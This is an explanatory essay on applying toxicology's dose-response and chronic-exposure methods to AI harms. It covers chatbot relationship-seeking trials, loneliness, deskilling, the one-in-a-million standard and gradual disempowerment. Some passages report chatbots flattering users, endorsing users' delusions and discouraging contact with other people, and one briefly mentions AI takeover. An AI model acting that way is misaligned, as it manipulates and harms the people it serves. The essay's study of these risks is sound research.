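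The NRC published its response in July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says it will be the most significant revision of the radiation rules since 1991 if it becomes final. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it rejected the idea of a fixed dose below which radiation poses no cancer risk. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations. The dose limits would mostly stay the same, and companies would have to take specified precautions as doses approached the limits.

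The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that they must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable (WXXI News, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the NRC got the science right and then proposed to let people receive more radiation to save the industry money (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). By the NRC's own model, a worker whose annual dose rose from 1 rem to 4 rem would have four times the added cancer risk and still be within the limit. Nieh doesn't expect existing reactors to change much, and the NRC estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, not counting effects it couldn't quantify. The proposed rule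 could take effect early in 2027. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026).

In the Red Book's terms, the order challenged an assumption of risk assessment, but the NRC kept that assumption and changed the risk management. In 2021 it had defended ALARA by saying that companies only had to make reasonable efforts to reduce doses. It now argues that in practice companies have felt obliged to keep reducing them without any sensible stopping point. That may be true, but it is an argument about cost and enforcement that the NRC could equally have made in 2021.

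A cautious default can be political too. The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose. When officials used it to ban artificial sweeteners, critics complained that the test rats had received unrealistically high doses.

Regulators have not chosen a default curve for chatbots. Developers have a reason to prefer a threshold, since in the companion chatbot example a threshold at one hour removes 62,500 cases from the estimate without any new data. The forever-chemicals essay argues that whoever controls such defaults controls the conclusions. The best protection for now is probably the Red Book committee's approach of requiring assessors to state which curve they assumed and why, preferably with the result under at least one other curve.

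### A trial with measured doses

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like a toxicologist's. The dose was how strongly an AI model tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had human experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the user's life.

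To control the dose, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, between −1 and 1. The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, acted warm and eager to be friends at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose in a straight line with λ, and its answers remained coherent.

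Written instructions would have controlled the dose less reliably. When simulated users asked models to change their manner mid-conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% between λ = −1.5 and λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials. Some of the effects of "relationship-seeking" may therefore come from flattery.

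In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people in each trial to one of five values of λ, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

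The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
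| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

Attachment peaked at a dose of λ = 0.5, as did engagement and the wish for future companionship, and the friendliest model put people off somewhat. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even so, a regulator who told the developer of a model at λ = 1 to halve its relationship-seeking would probably make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median model of 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, so typical models were moving towards the peak.

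In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. People's sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about two points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking ones. Most of that growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, although they weren't paid extra for the time.

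None of this measurably improved people's health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimates rule out an effect on either of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is like dropping two places from the middle of a group of 100 people.

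### One session or twenty

In toxicology, a single large dose and many small ones can have very different effects. Kirk and colleagues' two trials suggest that repetition matters for AI too. Relationship-seeking by the AI had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship or their belief that AI is conscious a month after a single session, but it increased both after four weeks of sessions. People were also about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

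This evidence is weaker than the evidence on λ, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. They recruited both groups from the same pool, but someone who signs up for four weeks of daily conversations may be more open to befriending a chatbot. People in the long trial also answered the questions on companionship and consciousness right after their last conversation, while people in the short trial answered them a month after theirs, so a single session may have had an effect that faded before they answered. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to one, five or twenty sessions and question everyone after the same delay.

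### Number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern that resembles addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They counted a participant as showing this pattern if sadness at parting rose over the month while the participant's ratings of the AI fell. About 23% did. To compare the groups, they used a figure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

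NNH = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

If 3% of patients on a drug get a rash and 1% of patients on a placebo do, the NNH is 1/0.02, or 50. For every 50 people who take the drug, one more gets a rash than would have otherwise.

About 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models, against 21% with relationship-avoiding models, which corresponds to a number needed to harm (NNH) of 23. The NNH was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics with people who had neither, the NNH was 11.

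In the NNH of 23, "harm" means that one line on a graph sloped up and another sloped down, perhaps only slightly. It is not a diagnosis, and the participants may have been well. The statistical evidence is also borderline. The test looked for an effect in only one direction and gave a p-value of 0.025, equivalent to 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test. By a rough calculation, the data fit anything from an NNH of 11 to no effect. The evidence for the combined figure of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

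Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the NNH measures the extra risk of a friendly model over a cold one. This baseline is unusual, because few people would choose a chatbot at λ = −0.5 or −1 as the alternative. Dividing ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users by 23, which gives about 35 million, would therefore not estimate how many people ChatGPT has made dependent.

An NNH also applies only to a particular dose and period. In the companion chatbot example, it is 100 at four hours a day. At 15 minutes a day, it is 1,600 if the linear model is right, and infinite if there is a threshold at one hour.

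### Do more hours do more harm?

Most public worry about chatbots concerns how long people spend using them, which Kirk and colleagues kept roughly constant. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, recorded usage time in a four-week trial of 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

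Participants chose for themselves how long to talk, so this does not establish a dose-response curve. Suppose that lonely people chat for 30 minutes a day, other people chat for ten, and the chatbot affects nobody. Heavier use would still go with more loneliness. The trial's random assignment supports conclusions about voice and topic, but its findings on time are no stronger than an ordinary survey's. Statisticians can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not for a bereavement in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative.

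Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to randomising time spent using AI. They blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, half of the users for two weeks and half for one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw other people in person more. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not clearly change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so the result isn't about AI companions.

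The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how many hours a day people had used AI. If loneliness were proportional to hours, the heaviest users should have gained the most. The benefit was larger for people who had had their accounts longer, perhaps because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. Smoking researchers often measure exposure in pack-years, the number of packs smoked a day multiplied by the number of years, and a similar measure for AI might work better than daily hours. But people who opened accounts early may also differ in other ways, and people are bad at estimating their own screen time, which could hide a real effect of hours.

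The trial has other limits. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced how lonely they said they felt. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people most dependent on it. The trial compared only two amounts of use, almost none and the usual amount, so it can show that use matters but not the shape of the dose-response curve.

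Some trials find no overall effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial this short and small could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. No trial has yet randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, which would be needed to plot the dose-response curve.

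### What is the dose?

A toxicologist can measure a dose by weighing the chemical, but an AI researcher first has to decide what to measure. For example, one hypothetical user of a chatbot is a programmer who uses it all afternoon, while another user of the same chatbot is unhappily married and asks it every evening what to do.

| Possible measure of dose | Programmer | Unhappy spouse |
|---|---|---|
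| Time per day | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Messages per day | 150 | 15 |
| Replies per day that flatter or claim affection | 2 | 10 |
| Share of personal decisions left to the AI | 0% | 60% |

The programmer's dose is nine times the spouse's when measured by time, but the spouse's is larger by the last two measures. Researchers who recorded only time would class the programmer as the heavy user and might conclude that heavy use is harmless.

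*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. More than half said that an AI had behaved in a potentially harmful way, for example by discouraging them from talking to other people. Those who relied more on AI tended to report more of this behaviour (a correlation of 0.35), but how often people used AI was almost uncorrelated with it (0.07 for emotional support and −0.09 overall). Younger people reported more of it without using AI more often. Reliance may be closer than frequency of use to the dose that matters, or people in distress may both rely on AI more and have riskier conversations, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

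Researchers sometimes combine several measures of chatbot use into one scale. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. Its seven-question scale includes daily time, how many chatbots a person feels able to confide in, and whether the person is proud of using them. A scale like this may predict wellbeing better than time alone, but nobody can use it to set a safe level of use, because if a high score goes with unhappiness, it isn't clear whether the user should chat less or confide less.

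Counting what the AI does is more practical. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) defines eight behaviours with a plausible route to psychological harm. Four involve the model presenting itself as human-like, for instance by claiming an inner life, and the other four concern its relationship with the user. A tester can recognise each behaviour in a single reply. A developer could therefore calculate a user's dose as the number of such replies per week, and reduce it without limiting how long anyone uses the product. It is not yet known whether more of these replies cause more harm, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the relation may not be simple.

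Risk may also build up with length of use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm and found that the people in them had used chatbots for a median of 12 months. Without a comparison with unharmed users, we can't tell whether longer use raises risk, because they may also have typically used chatbots for about a year.

However researchers measure dose, an update may change what an hour with a chatbot involves, whereas a milligram of benzene is the same substance every year. Kirk and colleagues' approach makes this problem easier to handle, because other researchers can score a new model for relationship-seeking and place it on the existing curve. They would still have to check that people respond to the new model in the same way.

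### Harms without a dose

Dose-response methods work best when the person who uses the product is also the person it harms, and when more use means more chances of harm. The medicines chatbot mostly meets these conditions, but Chatbot B, whose faulty update would give every user the same wrong dose, meets them less well. Someone who asks it one question a year could happen to ask during the week of the faulty update, and the total number of deaths depends mainly on whether the update is faulty.

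The victim of deliberate misuse may have had no exposure to AI at all. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with an AI model's help may never have used a chatbot. Amount of use is a poor measure of dose even if assessors count the attacker's use instead, because one successful conversation may be enough, and a million students asking about viruses would add nothing to the risk. The model's ability is a more sensible horizontal axis for such harms. Murray and colleagues used expert estimates to draw curves that convert a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success. These look like dose-response curves with ability in place of the dose. They may also have something like a threshold, since a weapon usually requires every step to work, and help with only some of them may be no use to the attacker.

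Discrimination is hard to describe in terms of dose for a different reason. When a hiring system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant receives one "dose", chosen by the employer, and reducing it would mean not considering the application. The useful questions are how often the system is wrong and for whom. If many employers use the same system, the rejections accumulate, and the combined harm belongs with the slow harms that spread beyond individual users.

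Even loneliness may not depend only on a person's own dose. Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial said that without AI they took their questions to friends, relatives and colleagues. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, the colleague also loses a conversation, even if they don't use AI. A trial that compares individual users would miss this effect because the colleague isn't in either group.

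## How are slow, cumulative harms assessed differently from sudden ones?

Ten drinks in one evening can kill a person, while ten drinks over a month probably do no noticeable harm. The total dose is the same, so an assessor needs to know the timing of an exposure as well as its size. Timing also affects whether anyone notices the harm. A car crash appears in a police report the same day, but nobody files a report when a doctor slowly gets worse at spotting tumours.

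### Acute and chronic

Toxicologists use "acute" and "chronic" for both exposures and effects. In animal tests, an acute exposure lasts up to 24 hours and a chronic one lasts more than three months, as Jarabek, in *Consideration of Temporal Toxicity Challenges Current Default Assumptions*, explains. These categories describe only how long the exposure lasts. An acute effect appears suddenly, while a chronic effect is slow to appear or lasts a long time. Either kind of exposure can cause either kind of effect, with AI as with chemicals:

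| | Sudden effect | Slow or late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short exposure | A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | A chatbot wrongly tells someone that a mole is harmless, and the cancer spreads over two years |
| Long exposure | A user has a psychotic episode after months of daily conversations | A doctor who relies on AI gets worse at working without it |

A cyberattack usually belongs with the robotaxi, although thieves may use stolen data years later.

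The same substance can also cause one harm quickly and another slowly. A large amount of benzene depresses the nervous system straight away, while small amounts over a long period can cause leukaemia, which a one-day test would not detect.

The delay between an exposure and the harm is called latency, and it makes a fast-growing product look safer than it is. Suppose a harm takes three years to appear and the number of users doubles every year. This year's cases come from exposures three years ago, when there were an eighth as many users as today. An assessor who divides this year's cases by this year's users will underestimate the risk by a factor of eight.

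Whether repeated exposures add up depends on recovery. Splitting a dose into smaller ones usually makes it less harmful, because the body removes some of the chemical or repairs some of the damage in between. Suppose a person takes in one milligram of a chemical a day. If the body removes half of what it holds each day, the amount in the body levels off at two milligrams. If it removes only 1% a day, the amount rises for more than a year and levels off at about 100 milligrams. Similarly, most people can make up the sleep they lose to one late night with a chatbot, but a friendship they neglect for a year may not recover.

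### Haber's rule

Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, found that a gas had the same lethal effect whenever its concentration C multiplied by the exposure time t came to the same number:

C × t = k

Suppose a gas causes a certain injury at 50 parts per million (ppm) over four hours, which makes k 200 ppm-hours. The rule predicts the same injury from 400 ppm over half an hour or 25 ppm over eight hours.

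Haber considered only brief exposures, and many gases fit a modified rule better:

Cⁿ × t = k

Jarabek cites a study of 20 substances in which n ranged from 0.8 to 3.5. When n is high, concentration matters much more than time. The table shows what concentration would cause the injury in the example:

| Exposure time | If n = 1 | If n = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 ppm | 74 ppm |
| 4 hours (measured) | 50 ppm | 50 ppm |
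| 8 hours | 25 ppm | 41 ppm |

If n is 3.5, a one-hour limit set with Haber's original rule could allow nearly three times the concentration that causes the injury. An eight-hour limit set the same way would be stricter than necessary. The original rule fails completely for some irritants, whose effect depends only on concentration, and for small amounts of chemicals that the body breaks down as fast as they enter.

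Regulators often have to estimate the effects of lifetime exposure, about two years for a rat, from a 90-day animal study. Haber's rule implies dividing the harmful dose by eight, and regulators commonly divide by ten. *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro* (Macko, Palosaari and Whelan, 2021) suggests that this may be far too much or far too little. The researchers exposed liver cells to five chemicals for 86 hours and tracked the concentration that killed half the cells. For two of the chemicals, including the cancer drug tamoxifen, this concentration barely changed after the first 30 hours. For the other three, including the pesticide rotenone, it kept falling. When the researchers extended the trends to 300 days, roughly the longest a human liver cell lives, rotenone's lethal concentration was about ten million times lower than tamoxifen's. The exact ratio is doubtful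 because 300 days is more than 80 times as long as the experiment. But a single measurement at the end of a short test would not have shown that the two chemicals behave differently over time.

Under Haber's rule, six hours of chatbot conversation in one day would be equivalent to six minutes a day for two months. Kirk and colleagues' trials suggest that repeated sessions have effects that a single session doesn't, but nobody has worked out an exponent for chatbots. There may not be one, because months of short sessions might make someone dependent, while a single long session might only tire them out.

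### Mental health crises after months of use

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 reports submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 reports and that of a relative, partner or friend in the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 of the people described had delusions, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those cases, the chatbot reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a suicide.

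The median duration of chatbot use was 12 months, which suggests chronic exposure, but only 64 reports included this information. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that recorded their duration. Subtracting four from 12 would not give the latency, because the two medians come from different sets of reports and some people may have kept using the chatbot after they fell ill.

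Another possible explanation is that some people used ChatGPT harmlessly for a long time and then fell ill within weeks of a change to the product. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations and released an update that it later admitted was too sycophantic. But the cluster may only reflect the growing number of users, or the form's opening in August, when those months were easiest to remember.

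These reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The people who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, and nobody checked the diagnoses. The clinicians often disagreed at first about whether a report described delusions. Relatives and friends mentioned isolation far more often than the people affected did, perhaps because they were asked about it directly on the form. The researchers treat the reports as an early warning and call for studies that follow people over time.

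*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chat records, which are more reliable than memory, to study 114 conversations that 110 adults had with AI companions. In 63% of the conversations, users showed signs of relying on the companion too much, for example by leaving important decisions to it. These signs appeared in only about 10% of the users' messages, so a safety test that scores one reply at a time would easily miss the pattern. Visible harm appeared in only 12 conversations. The study provides little evidence about how harm builds up over months, because half of the chat histories with usable dates covered a few hours or less.

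### Lost skills

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes the harms of AI at work as a chronic illness. It proposes that workers show no symptoms at first and only later lose skill, confidence and the ability to cope when the AI fails. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that draws a box around suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors did *without* the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to a review by Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients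 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The detection rate may also have changed for other reasons. Doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the tool arrived, according to Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, so they may have paid less attention to each one. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The later group also included more men (45%, compared with 38% in the earlier one), but men have more adenomas than women, so this difference should have raised the detection rate.

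*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per patient fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not fall, but the doctors found only about 90 in total, too few to rule out a drop of a fifth.

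A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted the patients in whom doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

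| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was clearly better or worse after using the tool than before. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is limited because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

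Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. This would reassure a hospital that plans to give up AI more than one that uses it every day and has to manage without it during an unexpected failure.

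Studies of a single session can't show whether skills fade over the long term. In a randomised study by researchers at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task with or without an AI assistant. Those who used AI scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, against 67% for the others, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. This shows that the engineers who used AI learned less from one task, but it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about other experiments in which people performed worse immediately after getting help from AI.

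Some lost skills don't matter. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine whom Rosenbluth interviewed, points out that once all doctors had stethoscopes, they got worse at examining hearts without them. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, replies that AI differs from a stethoscope because its performance can decline as the world changes, so people must still be able to tell when it is wrong.

### The environmental health analogy

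Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. They later found evidence linking PFAS to birth defects and prostate cancer. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and PFAS ended up in raincoats, food packaging, drinking water and people's blood. Independent scientists took decades to learn what the company's toxicologists had found.

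The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen tells this story in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) and fears that AI is following the same path. She argues that choosing an analogy for AI also means taking a side on who should control it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly want arms control and a small group of security-cleared experts in charge. People who compare it to electricity want investment and few restrictions. Bogen finds both comparisons incomplete and prefers a comparison to environmental health, where regulators have spent fifty years dealing with harms that are both acute and cumulative, hard to measure and politically contested.

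The analogy fits best where harm builds up without any single event that someone could investigate. In Bogen's example of hiring software, an outright rejection is easy to see, but the effect of consistently ranking some applicants a little lower accumulates unnoticed. Suppose a career has five rounds of promotion, and a biased ranking gives one group a 45% chance of passing each round while everyone else has 50%. About 3.1% of the others reach the top, but only 1.8% of the disadvantaged group do. A 10% disadvantage in each round becomes a 41% disadvantage overall, yet nobody in the group can prove that they missed a particular promotion because of the software.

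Victims of pollution have the same difficulty, because examining a cancer doesn't show which chemical caused it. Bogen suggests that AI policy could learn from how courts handle such cases. For example, courts sometimes presume that an exposure caused an illness, or require the company to prove that it didn't.

She concedes that the analogy has limits. The number of chemicals to regulate is limited and the physics of radiation doesn't change, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a small adjustment can make a model much safer or much less safe. Restricting a system that produces text or images can also restrict free expression, which isn't a concern with industrial chemicals.

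PFAS is also a case people remember because it turned out badly. Many other new products worried people and proved harmless, so we can't use PFAS to estimate how likely AI is to cause hidden harm. It better supports the argument for disclosure, because the company that makes a product often sees the evidence first. Nuclear weapons remain the closer comparison for the risk that someone uses AI to build a weapon, where one success could be a catastrophe and there is no gradual exposure to measure.

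### Slow harm to whole societies

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies a similar distinction to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In a *decisive* catastrophe, an extremely capable AI causes disaster abruptly, for instance by taking over. In an *accumulative* one, AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, job losses and declining trust, which weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could otherwise have managed.

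Gradual loss of a system's spare capacity can make sudden failures more frequent. Suppose that a country's payment system fails only when a shock exceeds its spare capacity, and that shocks twice as large are a quarter as common. If the system now fails once a century, halving its spare capacity makes it fail once every 25 years, and halving it again makes it fail about once every six, even though the shocks are no larger than before. AI could have this effect if banks came to depend on it and dismissed the staff who knew how to process payments by hand. After a failure, investigators would probably blame the shock that triggered it rather than the earlier loss of capacity.

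Nobody yet knows how much trust or spare capacity a society can lose before it is in danger. Kasirzadeh leaves these critical thresholds open, so her hypothesis describes a hazard without giving its probability.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that happens slowly, without a sudden final event. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on income taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, but that reason weakens if the state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead. Companies replace employees with AI to keep up with competitors, and AI produces more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Each step may look sensible, but people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in *Reframing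 AI Loss of Control*, 2026). Recovery would be difficult because people would have lost the influence they needed to reverse the process.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their interests might decide better. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies, in the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several local governments in an arms race all had AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it or find new ways to threaten each other. The co-author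 says the disagreement depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and there is no direct evidence on that yet.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for imagining a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a good reason not to treat either scenario as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the argument about incentives, because a strike works only if the employer needs the workers. People also have to notice a change before they can oppose it.

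Assessors could at least measure some of the changes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studies over time might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects occur. A government could track what share of its revenue comes from wages, or switch off a ministry's AI systems for a day and see what its staff can still do.

### Why slow harms go uncounted

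Most systems for tracking AI risk work best for sudden harms. Incident databases record events that have a date, a victim and an identifiable product. A gradual harm, such as a decline in a doctor's skill, is harder to record because it has no specific date, and a patient whose adenoma she misses may not find out for years, if ever.

If a harm typically takes a year to appear, a month of testing before release will probably miss it, however many people take part. Extending the test to a year would help, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

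Legal definitions can exclude slow harms. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident as catastrophic, so if a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides a year, one at a time, those deaths would not meet its definition. This limit is defensible, since other laws may cover individual deaths. But a developer that assessed only the risks in the definition would not look for these suicides.

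Epidemiologists assess chronic harm by following a group of people, called a cohort, for years. A cohort study of chatbots would recruit people before or as soon as they started using one. Surveying current users instead can hide the harm. If 2% of new users became seriously ill in their first year and stopped using the product, a survey of people who had used it for three years would include none of them, and researchers might conclude that long-term use is safe.

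The study would also need a comparison group of similar non-users, which OpenAI's figures on users in distress lack. Researchers would need records of which model each person used, when and for what, since few people can remember this accurately a year later. Developers hold these records and would have to share them in a form that protects users' privacy. The follow-up would have to last longer than the harm's latency and include people who stop using the product.

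### When nearly everyone uses the product

If everyone smoked a pack of cigarettes a day, comparing one person with another would never show that smoking causes lung cancer, only why some smokers get it and others don't. Exposure to AI is becoming similarly widespread. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, and people who avoid it may still have doctors, teachers and employers who use AI.

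Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones, but people choose how much they use AI, and the lightest users may already be affected. Researchers can also have people stop using AI, as Zhao and colleagues did when they blocked ChatGPT users from AI assistants, but this measures only the harm that reverses during the break. If AI has lowered someone's ability to concentrate by ten points and they recover four during a two-week break, the trial would measure an effect of four points.

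The effects are easier to measure while AI is still spreading. A health service that plans to give every hospital an AI tool could choose at random which hospitals get it first, then compare them with those still waiting. This costs little, but it works only until the last hospital has the tool. Organisations can also record how well people perform before introducing AI. The Polish study was possible only because figures on the doctors' unaided work had been collected before the tool was introduced, and a clinic that introduces AI today without collecting such figures can't collect them later.

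Even a random rollout may not help measure harms to a whole society, because the effects spread beyond the places that adopt AI first. Countries adopt it at different speeds, which allows some comparison, but they also trade, compete and share media. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loss of influence would eventually be global, no unaffected country would remain for comparison.

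## Where does the one-in-a-million standard come from, and can a number settle what is acceptable?

Assessors usually decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing their estimate with a limit, and the best-known limit is one in a million. Officials did not calculate that number, so anyone who wants a similar limit for AI should know how they arrived at it.

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

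Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries. The health secretary advised people not to buy any, which nearly ruined the growers. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), he then asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of such substances were safe.

Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), replied in *'Safety' Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that the question had no answer as it stood, because no experiment can prove that a dose is absolutely safe. Even if none of 1,000 rats develops a tumour, the rule of three shows only that the risk is probably below three in 1,000. Researchers therefore have to choose some small risk that counts as "virtual safety" before they can work out which doses exceed it. Mantel and Bryan assumed one in 100 million, but they called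 this choice arbitrary and said that other people could choose differently. Kelly reports that Mantel later said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a figure because of an exception to the Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogenic additives. Farmers could give animals a carcinogenic drug if officials could find "no residue" of it in the meat. The drug at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), which made cattle grow faster. If "no residue" meant an amount too small for the latest instruments to detect, the legal limit would fall whenever instruments improved. The FDA decided instead to use the risk of cancer to set how small a residue a test had to be able to detect.

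The FDA published its proposal in July 1973 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (38 FR 19226). It adopted Mantel and Bryan's method and their figure of one in 100 million, and it too described the result as arbitrary. Its final rule, in February 1977 (42 FR 10412), raised the permitted lifetime risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. The agency explained the increase in a new proposal in March 1979 (44 FR 17070). *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* reproduces the main passages.

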